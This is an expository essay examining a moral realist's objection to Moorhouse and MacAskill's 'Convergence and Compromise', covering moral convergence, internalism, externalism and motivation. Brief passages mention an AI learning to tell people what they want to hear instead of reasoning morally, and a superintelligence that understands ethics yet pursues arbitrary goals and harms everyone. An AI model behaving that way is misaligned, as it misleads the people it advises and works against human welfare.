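# Moral Realism, Convergence and Motivation: An Objection to "Convergence and Compromise"

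## What does "Convergence and Compromise" argue, and where does the realist object?

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), part of the research organisation Forethought's series on "better futures", Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask how good the long-run future is likely to be if humanity survives the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Much other work on the long-term future is about avoiding extinction or a takeover by AI. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people with advanced technology and plenty of time to think would agree on the correct moral view and then act on it. Much of their case rests on metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral claims are and what could make them true.

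### No easy eutopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill take their starting assumption from their previous essay in the series, Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, which compares reaching an excellent future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The ship is more likely to arrive if the island is large and near, if the crew navigate well and steer for it, or if a few small boats can make the landing without everyone on board. They argue that the island is small and far away.

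"Convergence and Compromise" defines "excellent" numerically. A best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A eutopia has at least 90% of that future's value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%. These fractions are defined by comparing gambles. For example, eutopia is more than twice as good as another future if a coin flip between eutopia and near-term extinction would be better than getting the other future for certain. This scale is demanding, and the paper acknowledges that its claim is not intuitively obvious by this standard.

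They argue that a single moral error can lose most of the value the future could have had. Suppose a hundred billion people live free, happy and peaceful lives alongside a far larger number of conscious digital beings. If the law treats those beings as software that owners can use as they like, most of the minds in existence may fare much worse than they could have. Owning them may be wrong even if they enjoy their work. If the law instead gives them full voting rights, their faster-growing population soon outvotes everyone else, and on moral views that value something distinctively human, almost everything worthwhile could be lost. In either case, the contented humans might not notice anything wrong.

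A toy model in the same essay shows how errors like this compound. The value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03 and one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, so the average is worth roughly a fifteenth as much. If the five factors were averaged instead of multiplied, a typical future would score 0.5, against about 0.87 at the same percentile, which would make it mostly great. Whether eutopia is hard to reach therefore depends on whether value behaves like a product, so that one bad factor greatly lowers the total. "Convergence and Compromise" assumes that it does, and the realist does not need to dispute this.

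### What would have to converge

If only a narrow range of futures is very good, it would be a strange coincidence to reach one without anyone aiming for it. The most direct hope is what Moorhouse and MacAskill call widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, or WAM-convergence, in which most people with power come to an accurate understanding of what makes the future good and are significantly motivated to pursue it.

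"Widespread" refers to how much power people hold as well as how many of them there are. If one person ruled the world, only that person's views would matter, and someone confident enough in convergence should expect even a global dictator to work out what is best and do it. "Convergence and Compromise" reports that a surprising number of people who read its drafts believed this.

"Accurate" rules out agreement on the wrong thing. Values in many countries have drifted towards liberal democracy over the last two centuries, and people who grew up with modern values will naturally judge this to be progress towards the truth, whether or not it is.

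The dispute with the realist depends on the word "motivational", which needs a distinction from the philosophy of language. Suppose Alice helps the poor, fights racism and supports a friend, believing these are the best things she could do. If she would carry on unchanged after learning that something else was better, she wants to do good *de re*, meaning that she wants particular things which happen to be good. If she would switch, she wants to do good *de dicto*, meaning that she wants to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. In that case she also has a reason to find out what is best. A footnote to the forum version of *Convergence and Compromise* gives an everyday parallel. Bob may ask for the manager because the manager is his friend, or because he has a complaint for whoever holds the job.

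WAM-convergence requires motivation *de dicto*. If the best future is strange and hard to find, people attached to particular familiar goods will reach it only by luck. "Convergence and Compromise" acknowledges that academic philosophers tend to look down on this motivation as "fetishistic", but holds that at least some people may need it if the target is narrow.

"Convergence and Compromise" also restricts the question to "reasonably good conditions", meaning conditions without blockers that would stop even people who agree and care. Such blockers include extinction, an early decision that bound later generations, a false idea so catchy that people could not give it up, and a future shaped by evolutionary competition without anyone choosing it. The paper's doubt about WAM-convergence therefore concerns what people would do if things went fairly well.

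### Realism, anti-realism and motivation

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) defines moral realism as the view that there are objective facts about value, true independently of what anyone thinks. Some philosophers use the term more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) opens with the common core of realist views, which requires only that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true.

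The difference affects how we classify subjectivism, the view that what is right or good depends on somebody's actual or idealised preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a diamond, which is made of carbon whatever people think. It is worth $1,000 only because of what people think, but it is still true that it is worth that much. Subjectivists hold that moral truths are like the truth about the diamond's price. They are realists on the loose definition and anti-realists on MacAskill's, which is the definition used here. The other anti-realists are non-cognitivists, who think that moral judgements do not aim at truth at all (they might express attitudes, for example), and error theorists, who think that moral judgements aim at truth but are never true.

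A separate dispute is about whether moral judgement necessarily motivates. Internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without being moved, at least a little, to avoid it, and externalists deny this. The test case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) is the amoralist, a rational person who seems to make moral judgements but is completely indifferent to them. Internalists say that such a person is either insincere or has not grasped the moral concepts, while externalists see no contradiction. Present-day internalists do allow that stronger desires can outweigh the moral motive and that depression or weakness of will can defeat it.

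Most professional philosophers favour moral realism, but they are split on moral motivation. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which 1,785 philosophers completed, 62% of those who answered the question on realism accepted or leaned towards it, and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. Some of the 62% may be realists only in a loose sense. On an optional, more detailed question, which fewer people answered, 32% favoured naturalist realism, 27% non-naturalism (both usually understood as robust kinds of realism) and 21% constructivism, which often counts as anti-realist on the stricter definition. On motivation, 41% of 1,429 respondents favoured internalism and 39% externalism, with another 12% undecided (PhilPeople, *Moral motivation*). In a comparable set of departments, internalism led by 35% to 30% in 2009, but externalism led by 33% to 30% in 2020. An argument that worked only for internalists,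 or only for externalists, would leave out a large part of the profession, and Moorhouse and MacAskill try to cover both groups.

### The argument in two branches

Their main argument against WAM-convergence divides on whether moral realism is true.

If moral realism is true, Moorhouse and MacAskill think WAM-convergence is more likely than it would otherwise be, because people have something to converge on. But a moral truth that doesn't depend on human preferences may be very different from them, and would probably strike most people as weird or even alien. People might learn it and not be motivated to act on it, or, if believing it would motivate them, might prefer not to learn it.

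If realism is false, the gap between moral requirements and what people want shrinks, since on subjectivism the requirements come from what people want. But agreement between people becomes unlikely.

On the simplest subjectivism, outcome A is better than outcome B if and only if you prefer A. "Accurate" convergence would then mean that the world comes to share your present preferences. The world cannot come to share everybody's, because people's preferences differ and many are about the person who has them (everyone minds their own hunger more than a stranger's). "Convergence and Compromise" allows for one sort of exception. If someone asks only that friends and family live well and that the rest of the future is not dreadful, their target is so easy to meet that convergence hardly matters, and the claim of "no easy eutopia" is false for them.

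More sophisticated subjectivists appeal to the preferences of an idealised version of you who has the facts and has thought things through. Everyone's idealised versions might agree if there were one correct way to idealise. But people usually become subjectivists because they are suspicious of objective correctness, and a uniquely correct procedure would reintroduce it. It is also unclear why you should follow that procedure rather than the one you in fact endorse. If each person idealises in their own way, "Convergence and Compromise" identifies two sets of "free parameters", meaning choices that neither logic nor the facts will settle.

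One set lies in ethics itself. Two people might reflect for as long as they like and both end up as classical utilitarians, who think that the best future is the one with the greatest surplus of happiness over suffering. They would still have to agree on what happiness is, which brains or other physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including kinds nobody has ever had. If one wanted to fill the galaxies with something like a mathematician's absorption in a proof and the other with something like bodily bliss, each would think the other's galaxies were mostly wasted.

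"Convergence and Compromise" uses a point from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why the word "pleasure" will not settle the matter. Quenching a thirst, listening to music, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. A realist can still say that some of these are better than others, but for an anti-realist, nothing in the experiences themselves fixes the ranking. Anti-realists might instead converge on whichever brain states attract people most strongly. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this idea interesting, but answer that people already value plenty of experiences that do not attract them in that sense, such as hard exercise and sad films.

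The example depends heavily on the earlier essay. If a near miss kept most of the value, two utilitarians who prefer slightly different kinds of bliss would each lose little if the other got their way. The authors expect a near miss to lose most of the value, because they think value per unit of resources is fat-tailed, meaning that a few kinds of experience would be so much better than the rest that the vast majority would achieve less than half as much. Someone who doubts this will think the two utilitarians are much closer to agreement than the authors do.

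Non-utilitarians must also decide which theory of welfare is right, whether anything besides welfare matters, how to trade one good against another, and whether extra amounts of a good count for less and, if so, on what curve. Reflection itself adds more free parameters, because people must decide how to resolve conflicts among their own preferences, how much weight to give intuition against simplicity, and how far from their starting point they are willing to end up. "Convergence and Compromise" models reflection as a random walk in which everyone starts from the same point. The expected distance between any two walkers then grows with the square root of time, so more reflection means more disagreement. This result assumes that nothing pulls the walkers towards one place, which is fair on anti-realism but which a realist denies.

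Some readers replied that after reflection they would want other people to get what those people want, which would bring anti-realists closer together. "Convergence and Compromise" accepts this as a reason to expect convergence, but doubts it is a strong one because both parties will have changed enormously. It compares the reply to a six-year-old's certainty that a friend will be their best friend for life. The comparison fits affection between particular people better than a general wish that others do well, which need not depend on their staying the same. Even so, sharing that wish would still leave people far from agreeing on the details.

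### MacAskill's estimates

Despite these arguments, Will MacAskill has raised his estimate of the expected value of the future given survival, as a share of the best feasible future. He put it below 1% when he wrote *What We Owe the Future* (2022), moved to nearly 10% after meeting some of the essay's arguments, and settled on 5–10% after working through them in depth. In a short forum summary of the essay, he sets aside the risk of astronomical suffering and attributes the rise mainly to the chance that a minority with accurate values could trade with everyone else, rather than to WAM-convergence.

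### The realist's objection

A moral realist can accept the whole anti-realist branch of the argument and still object to the realist branch. If there are moral truths, people who reflect for longer, with better information and far more capable advisers, should tend to find them. And people who see what is best will often want to bring it about.

Moorhouse and MacAskill anticipated this objection. They had met the optimistic view among readers of their drafts and in conversation, rather than in a named critic's published work, and MacAskill was surprised to hear it in conversation even from people with quite anti-realist views. Moorhouse, who co-wrote both essays, has not dismissed it since. Answering questions in a later *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, he said that someone could coherently want whatever is ultimately valuable and trust the processes that guide the future to converge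 on it. He thought such positions less tenable than they first appear, but "not totally doomed".

The dispute affects whether securing survival or improving the future that follows would add more value. MacAskill gives an example with an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would then add 2% of the best feasible value, while making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72%. If the realist is right and a surviving future would be worth 90% of the best, removing the threats would add 18% and improving the future would add 8%, making survival the larger problem.

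## Why would reflection lead people to the correct moral view?

Spelled out, the realist's objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants.
2. Better reasoning, with better information, tends to bring people's moral beliefs closer to those truths.
3. AGI will make far better reasoning available than people have ever had.
4. So people's moral beliefs will converge on the truth.

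Premise 1 is moral realism. A common doubt about it is that evolution gave people moral beliefs because those beliefs were useful, whether or not they were true. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Debate*, replies that one could debunk love in the same way, since believing you are in love helps you reproduce, and that this explanation of love would be very unintuitive. An anti-realist answer, *Morality isn't objective*, accepts the parallel and says it is quite plausible that love is just a product of evolutionary pressure.

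The argument relies more on Premise 2, which realism does not guarantee, because there could be moral facts that nobody ever finds. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, notes that most realists think people can know some moral truths, but that realism does not require this.

### The random walk and the pull

The random-walk model of reflection helps show what premise 2 adds. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025) compares people today to two walkers who have gone only ten metres from the same spot. The walkers' closeness now is weak evidence about where they will be after 100 miles.

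We can make this precise with this reference's own small model. Each person's moral view is a point in a space of d dimensions. Two people start at the same point and drift independently, with variance σ² per unit of time in each dimension. After time t, the expected squared distance between them is 2dσ²t, which grows without limit. If we also add a pull towards one fixed point, the truth, so that each view tends to move towards it at a rate of θ times its distance from it, the expected squared distance between the two views levels off at dσ²/θ.

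Take d = 2 and σ² = 1, and measure separation by the square root of the expected squared distance:

| Pull (θ) | Separation at t = 100 | Separation at t = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 19 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

At t = 100, the weak pull is almost impossible to distinguish from no pull, although it makes a large difference in the long run. We may therefore learn little from a short history of moral reflection about whether there is a pull. The pull also makes starting points matter less over time, so a realist who believes in it should expect aliens and AIs to end up with moral views close to those of humans.

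Even if reflection pulls people toward the moral truth, the pull may be too weak to bring them close enough. Suppose a mostly-great future requires views within one unit of the truth. After a long time, a walker is that close only about 10% of the time if the pull's strength, θ, is 0.1, and about 63% of the time if θ is 1. "No easy eutopia" implies that the required distance is small, so the realist needs a strong pull or very little drift.

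The pull must also be toward the truth. In the discussion under MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, a reader, OscarD, suggested that a few people who seek the good might gradually move everyone else in the right direction. Moorhouse agreed that this would work if better moral views were on average more persuasive, but worried that bad views might spread more easily, even among people with access to very good abstract reasoning. OscarD thought true views were unlikely to be less catchy because they are true, unless the truth is very convoluted. Even then, he said, the simple views that win might be close approximations to the truth, which is somewhat reassuring, though less so if the target is narrow.

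"Convergence and Compromise" gives two examples of what might lead people to the correct moral view when they reflect. The arguments for that view might be much stronger than the arguments for its rivals, or good experiences might incline the people who have them to believe that those experiences are good.

### Fewer mistakes

In "Convergence and Compromise", Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that much apparent moral disagreement is about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other disagreements may come from errors in reasoning that people would recognise if someone pointed them out, and AI seems well suited to resolving both kinds. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's speculation that the human brain is so unsuited to philosophy that our most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs. They also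 think it very likely that AI will eventually do ethical reasoning better than any human, and they expect each person to be able to run billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years. By accepting these points, and that realism makes WAM-convergence more likely, they grant premise 3 and part of premise 2.

Moorhouse has since added a caution about premise 3. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, he saw no strong reason why AIs could not in principle reason morally as humans do. But he noted that a skill is much easier to train when there is plenty of uncontroversial data about the right answers, and people often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like. An AI might instead learn something that resembles moral reasoning but is closer to telling people what they want to hear.

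"Convergence and Compromise" mainly replies to the optimist that people who make no factual or conceptual mistakes could still reach very different moral views, because they start from different intuitions and endorse different ways of reflecting. A realist can say that this begs the question. If there is a moral truth, a way of reflecting that leads away from it is defective, even if the people using it can't easily see the defect. But the realist then has to explain how anyone would find the defect, since correcting factual and logical errors won't be enough.

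One critic of the "Better Futures" series complains that the essay assumes, without argument, that if people can reach correct moral views at all, they will do so by reflecting. The critic also raises moral sense theory, on which people detect right and wrong with something like a sense, and points out that an AI might lack that sense. I think this criticism is a bigger problem for the realist than for Moorhouse and MacAskill, because premise 2 is the assumption the critic questions. If something other than reflection draws people toward the correct moral view, more reflection may only change their views without bringing them closer to it.

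A forum exchange about utopia raises a different difficulty. One commenter argued that most of what we call bad values in humans comes from objective mistakes about the world and moral philosophy, which future reflection can be expected to correct. Another replied that these mistakes are not "innocent", because people hold many false beliefs that help them in status games, and because they protect their values from examination. The second commenter added that people in the past showed loyalty by going to church constantly and avoiding sceptics, and that in future they might show it by asking their AIs to lock in their beliefs.

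Premise 2 can survive this reply, since good reasoning could still track the truth for anyone who engages in it. The problem is the step from premise 3 to the conclusion, because making better reasoning available does not make people use it. A third participant asked whether most *good* values might also rest on mistakes. A realist can answer that correcting those mistakes would still bring people closer to the truth. Someone who rejects realism and just hopes that reflection will preserve the values they like has a harder time answering.

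### The desires of fully rational people

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith went beyond premise 2 and claimed that fully rational people would converge in what they *desire*. If he is right, people who reached agreement this way would also be motivated to act on it. His fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, deliberates correctly, is free of things like depression and apathy, and cares that their desires form a coherent, justified whole.

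Smith (2024) explains in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* that he thought this list was not enough because people could meet every condition on it and still want very different things, and then what is desirable would vary from person to person. He therefore added the requirement that rational desires be ones on which everyone who met the other conditions would converge. This is a claim about what "desirable" means and leaves open whether anything is desirable, so Smith also had to claim that we have some reason to expect this convergence.

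In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, David Sobel (1999) argues that Smith did not adequately justify either claim. Against the first, he holds that it is coherent to think my rationally optional projects give reasons to me and not to you. There would still be a fact about what reasons each of us has, and we could argue about it.

The second claim has a problem with tastes, since nobody expects perfect reasoning to make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Smith answered by treating tastes as part of a person's circumstances. A beer drinker can agree that if he preferred wine, the good wine at the local bar would be a reason to go there. Sobel thinks this may well work for tastes but not for ideals. He borrows an example from Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. Gibbard also opposes cruelty, and he wants to avoid it even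 if he comes to want to be cruel. Full convergence would therefore require rational people to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and to share the ideals. Some of these ideals are personal, such as always dressing fashionably, and people can hold them without thinking that anyone who lacks them is irrational or immoral.

Sobel's objection is strong against Smith but weaker against the realist, who needs only moral *beliefs* to converge. Two people can agree about what is good and have quite different ideals for their own lives. Smith now says the route he took in 1994 "leads to a dead end". He still thinks morality is objective, but now argues that certain moral requirements follow from what it is to be a reflective agent.

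### Past agreement and moral progress

Smith expected convergence partly because moral argument has tended to produce agreement, which he thought was best explained by people converging on moral truths. Hassan finds versions of this argument in Peter Singer, David Brink and Michael Huemer as well. Huemer points to changed attitudes towards slavery, war, torture, women's suffrage and colonisation, a trend he thinks has run for millennia and reached virtually every country. He thinks that slavery ended because it was unjust, and that people can come to know moral truths by reason, much as they come to know mathematical ones. He also argues that anti-realists who would treat divergence as evidence against realism must treat convergence as evidence for it.

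Hassan grants the trend for the sake of argument and offers other explanations for it. Skilful or attractive speakers persuade their audiences. People also conform. In a 1936 experiment by M. A. Sherif, people in a dark room at first reported very different movements of a spot of light, but their reports converged once they had to describe the movements to the group. Rulers have rewarded agreement and punished dissent, as when Islamic states taxed non-Muslims. And a society may want agreement for its own sake, just as a football team needs everyone to wear the same colour, whatever it is.

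Realists reply that separate accidents can't explain changes in the same direction across so many issues and places. Hassan answers with genealogies, histories that explain the whole pattern by social or psychological causes. For example, Shaun Nichols suggests that norms which resonate with human emotions are more likely to survive. Hassan concludes that the mere possibility of such explanations is enough to undermine the realists' argument. That seems too strong to me. If convergence is even somewhat more likely when there are moral truths to find, it is some evidence for them. But Hassan is right that a realist who wants to claim more than this needs historical evidence that good arguments caused most of the change. His argument concerns ordinary moral opinion, and he leaves open what agreement among moral philosophers would show.

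In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill likewise call past agreement and progress weak evidence. They point out that people agree about goods such as health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter both want to cure diseases today. With much more advanced technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, and the second might see little value in that.

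They also doubt that the record is as good as it looks. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, might regret that the US fertility rate ever fell below four, since the country would otherwise have over a billion people. The same utilitarian would count the growth of factory farming as moral regress. The world's values may not even be converging. A footnote to Forethought's essay cites a study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, which found that Western countries and the rest of the world grew further apart over 40 years on matters such as divorce and homosexuality, though Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not vetted the study.

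I find it more worrying for the realist that much past progress happened because mistreated groups protested and organised, which chickens and people who do not yet exist cannot do. Designers could also make digital minds that never complain. So whatever drove progress on slavery and women's rights may be missing for the questions that matter most to the long-run future, and argument would have to produce progress without it.

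### Experiences that reveal their value

The other possible source of a pull is direct experience rather than argument. On the view that Moorhouse and MacAskill call "meta-ethical hedonism", goodness is a property of conscious experiences, we have direct access to it, and encountering it makes us more likely to believe that the experience is good. A footnote in Forethought's essay compares this with pain. It is hard to imagine being in intense pain without believing you are, or believing you are when you aren't. Perhaps the goodness of an experience is equally obvious to whoever has it.

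This would help the realist a lot, because it could work on minds with very different starting points. If two utilitarians disagreed about which kind of bliss is best, they could try both. "Convergence and Compromise" grants that the view has some merit but says nobody should be at all confident in it. The paper also suggests that the best experiences may be so alien that most people could not have them and remain themselves, as a bat could not learn what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. Those people would never get the evidence. And even if I learn from experience that some state is good, I still don't know how many people should exist to enjoy it, or whether anything besides experience matters.

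### Convergence without realism

Someone who rejects premise 1 may still expect convergence. In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), Richard Ngo asks what would happen if people had to restate their values in very different concepts. At what he calls the anti-realist end of a spectrum of possible answers, which he has defended, similar values would end up far apart because small details of the restatement matter. At the realist end, very different values would turn out to refer to aspects of the same thing.

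The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt defended a view nearer the other end in a 2024 forum post, which Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024) recommends along with comments by Wei Dai and Lukas Gloor. His "convergent morality thesis" is that some non-tiny fraction of possible minds would, after extended reflection, want approximately the same things, and that these are also the things *we* would end up thinking were good. He gives the thesis a probability of around 75%, up from 60% in a draft two years earlier, but says that the number feels "non-robust".

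The convergence thesis does not need realism because it is a prediction about where minds end up. Shared evolutionary pressures and the logic of living in societies might be enough to bring them together. Realism does not strictly imply the thesis either. Cotton-Barratt's evidence is mostly about humans. He says that people who reflect seem to reach conclusions that would have persuaded their former selves, and that he is more inclined to move towards the views of smart people who have thought long about a question than away from them. A commenter replied that this shows some shared assumptions and methods, but not enough overlap for convergence, and that conformism might explain the overlap.

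Cotton-Barratt also considers a society that deeply values paperclips and another that deeply values staples. Both might work out rules against stealing, since such rules help any society run well, but they would still disagree about stationery. Human morality might be a similar mix. He divides the possibilities as follows:

- 40% that each human would end up with significantly different values
- 15% that many humans would converge, but on something peculiar to humans
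- 45% that humans would converge on something that at least some aliens would reach too

Only the last of these clearly fits his thesis, so much of his 75% must come from elsewhere. He suggests another route, in which minds that cannot communicate still reach a grand bargain by reasoning about one another. A commenter objected that this is a compromise between minds that did not converge, which seems right to me. Without the bargain, his own split supports something closer to 45%. Gloor, an anti-realist, expects some convergence but thinks people often overstate it.

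Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider the middle possibility less likely than the other two. They argue in Forethought's essay that shared human preferences are too weak to bring people to one narrow target. If humans do converge, the cause is probably something about the world, which should lead aliens and AIs to converge as well. This is compatible with moral realism, as Moorhouse acknowledged in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*.

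## Would people act on the correct moral view if they knew it?

Even if the realist is right that better reflection will bring most people's moral beliefs to the truth, WAM-convergence also requires people to act on those beliefs. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill agreed that everyone might find the correct moral theory and still prefer to pursue their own goals, which he called "the most likely failure".

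### The motivation reply

The argument in Forethought's essay is short:

1. If moral realism is true, the correct moral view does not depend on what people want, so it is probably further from their wants than it would be if realism were false.
2. If externalism is true, people can believe the correct view and have no motivation to act on it.
3. If internalism is true, believing the correct view would motivate people, so those who expect it to go against their interests may prefer not to learn it.
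4. Either way, we should not be confident that people will act on the correct view.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use charitable giving to illustrate steps 2 and 3. Some of us come to believe that we ought to donate and still don't, and some of us don't want to hear a lecture on the subject, perhaps because we suspect it would persuade us.

"Convergence and Compromise" states the conclusion more strongly elsewhere, calling it "unlikely" that people will be motivated to act on the correct view. The steps support only the weaker conclusion, because steps 2 and 3 are about what people can or might do. But the weaker conclusion is still a problem for the realist, who needs both widespread belief and enough motivation.

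Suppose, using numbers invented for this reference, that there is an 80% chance that most people with power come to believe the correct view, and a 20% chance that they are sufficiently motivated to act on it if they do. The chance of both is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. Making widespread belief certain would increase this only to 20%, while a 60% chance of sufficient motivation would increase it to 48%. So someone can be very optimistic about moral knowledge and still think WAM-convergence unlikely.

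These numbers suit an externalist. If internalism is true and people avoid the truth, most of the reduction comes from the probability of widespread belief, because people who refuse to learn the correct view never believe it. An internalist might therefore put widespread belief at 20% and sufficient motivation at 80%, which also gives 16%. Using 20% for both would give 4%, but that would be double counting.

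### Would the truth be alien?

Step 1 is easiest to defend as a comparison with subjectivism, because moral facts that are independent of our wants could still be close to them. Some realists, such as Richard Boyd, identify goodness with a cluster of things that meet human needs, which would make the moral truth fairly familiar.

An alien truth also fits awkwardly with the realist's claim that reflection leads people to the truth, a difficulty that Moorhouse and MacAskill do not discuss. Reflection has to start from people's existing moral intuitions. If those intuitions are decent evidence, the truth should at least somewhat resemble what people already believe, and if they are almost worthless as evidence, it is hard to see how reflection would lead anyone to the truth. Moorhouse and MacAskill could answer that people might be right about theft and cruelty and still find the truth about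 digital minds or the best possible experiences bizarre. Those unfamiliar questions matter most if there is no easy eutopia.

The charity examples don't involve anything alien. Everyone understands why a rich person might owe money to the poor, and people hesitate because giving is expensive. So people could find it hard to act on a familiar moral truth but easy to act on a very strange one, for example if it concerned distant galaxies that nobody had other plans for.

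### Believing without acting

David Brink (1989) defended externalism in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* by asking philosophers to take the amoralist seriously. Some internalists answer that the amoralist uses "wrong" only in an inverted-commas sense, to mean what other people call wrong.

In *Author Replies to Critics* (2001), Svavarsdóttir says that her main aim in *Moral Cognitivism and Motivation* (1999) was to undermine the internalist's constraint on accounts of moral judgement. Her example in the 1999 article is Patrick, who could help a victim of political persecution at no apparent risk. He agrees that he is morally obliged to help but can't be bothered. Svavarsdóttir thinks we should not rule out in advance that he means what he says.

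These cases support the motivation reply less than they seem to, because they show only that a person can hold a moral belief without being motivated by it. If one person in a thousand were like Patrick, externalism would be true, and the other 999 might still act on their moral beliefs.

Externalists generally accept that good people's motives tend to follow their moral judgements, but Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* that externalism cannot explain this well. Suppose a good person who has always voted libertarian becomes convinced that it is right to vote for the social democrats, and so becomes motivated to do it. On Smith's view, the new judgement brings the new motive with it. Externalists, he says, must instead derive the motive from a standing desire to do whatever is right, *de dicto*. But good people care directly about honesty, or about their children, and Smith thinks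 that caring about these things only because they are right is a moral "fetish".

Svavarsdóttir answers that a desire to be moral need not work like that, because it can lead the voter to care directly about what the social democrats stand for. A good person then has both kinds of concern. Smith's defenders reply that the *de dicto* desire is a fetish even when it is only part of the motive. Bosco (2025) recently challenged Smith's charge in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*

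Whether the motive is admirable doesn't matter much for convergence. Even a fetish could lead people to the best future if enough of them had it. Smith's good person, whose motives follow their moral judgements, would even count as motivated *de dicto* in Forethought's sense, but might have less reason to look for what is best.

Moorhouse and MacAskill concede in a footnote to "Convergence and Compromise" that, on strong forms of realism, people might acquire the desire to promote the good *de dicto* while reflecting, even if they did not start with it. This concession is more useful to the realist, because externalism is no obstacle to WAM-convergence if people commonly acquire that desire. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not estimate how common this would be.

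### Would greater intelligence bring motivation?

Bentham's Bulldog (2023), in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent might act on the correct moral view. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant AI might want only to make paperclips. The post borrows Derek Parfit's case of a man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that a fully rational person would stop being indifferent to pain on Tuesdays. He thinks that an agent vastly more intelligent than any human would similarly see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its goals. He gives the orthogonality thesis about a 50% chance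 of being true.

Commenters objected that Parfit's man has made no mistake that intelligence could fix. He knows that Tuesday is an arbitrary label and that the pain will be just as bad then. His preferences are ridiculous but consistent. So the argument works only if a very intelligent agent would also respond correctly to reasons, which is the point in dispute.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung defends the possibility of a superintelligence with bad goals. Such a system might write the best ethics papers and still want only paperclips. It would have no motive to change that goal, since changing it would lead to fewer paperclips. Strong internalism does not rule this out, because internalists only deny that the system makes genuine moral judgements. If it says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, Dung notes, it is "not comforting" to learn that it was insincere.

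This point applies to people too. Internalists can accept that a professor of moral philosophy might understand ethics very well and not care, as long as we don't call the professor's opinions sincere moral judgements. If everyone were like this professor, there would be plenty of moral expertise but no WAM-convergence. Dung also thinks that realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists. If so, step 2 matters more than step 3 to many who would raise the realist's objection.

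But Dung's argument is mainly about AI. Dung answers the objection that humans revise their final goals by saying that our most basic drives, such as those for food and air, don't change. Dung also allows that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI systems but not in humans, since developers can train an AI to pursue almost any reward. Bentham's Bulldog explains intelligent but immoral people partly by weakness of will, which he thinks a fully rational AI would not have. Neither argument settles what ordinary people would do if they knew the moral truth.

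### How much motivation does internalism guarantee?

Internalism guarantees only some motivation. Someone who sincerely judges that they ought to give away half their income, feels a slight pull to do so and gives 1% is no counterexample to it. WAM-convergence requires people to be "significantly" motivated, and nothing in internalism gets us from slight to significant. (Whether slight motivation might be enough in a very rich world is a separate question.)

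Moorhouse and MacAskill also pass over a difference between internalism and WAM-convergence. Internalists usually make their claim about judgements of what one ought to do, while WAM-convergence is about what makes the future good. I could agree with you about which use of a galaxy would be best and still think I am entitled to use my own galaxy as I like. I would not then have made a judgement that internalists say must motivate me.

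### Can people avoid a truth they have not found?

Step 3 assumes that people can avoid the correct view before they know what it is. A vague suspicion may be enough. People put off medical tests without knowing the results, and someone who fears that reflection would lead them to give up their money or their faith can decline to reflect. MacAskill and Moorhouse list self-interest, identity and ideology among the things people might protect this way.

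But people can avoid the truth on purpose only if their suspicions about it are roughly right. The stranger the truth is, the harder it is to tell which inquiries would lead to it, and if it is as strange as step 1 suggests, people may come across it while looking into something else.

Avoidance is also harder once the correct view is common knowledge, because you would keep encountering it through your friends, your children and your AI assistant. At that point you would have to reject the view or put it out of your mind, as many people do with the arguments against eating meat. Avoidance could prevent widespread belief only if a great many people started early and kept it up.

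MacAskill thinks technology could make this easier. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined religious fundamentalists and ideologues who see even considering alternatives as a danger to their faith. In future they could control what information reaches them, or modify themselves so that they never think of the alternatives.

He also described how people might remove their motivation but keep their beliefs. Suppose a group plans to pool its money for something that every member values a little. A member who edited out that value would no longer have any reason to contribute, and if everybody did this, nobody would still care. Someone who cares about the good has a reason not to edit themselves this way, since less good would come about, but the reason is weak if they care only a little.

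### Refusing an AI's moral advice

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people would follow an AI's moral conclusions, even if it became better than any human at ethics. They ask you to imagine buying your partner a birthday present. You might suspect that, after countless years of reflection, you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests special weight and would spend the money differently. Most people would probably still buy the present rather than do what that future self recommends.

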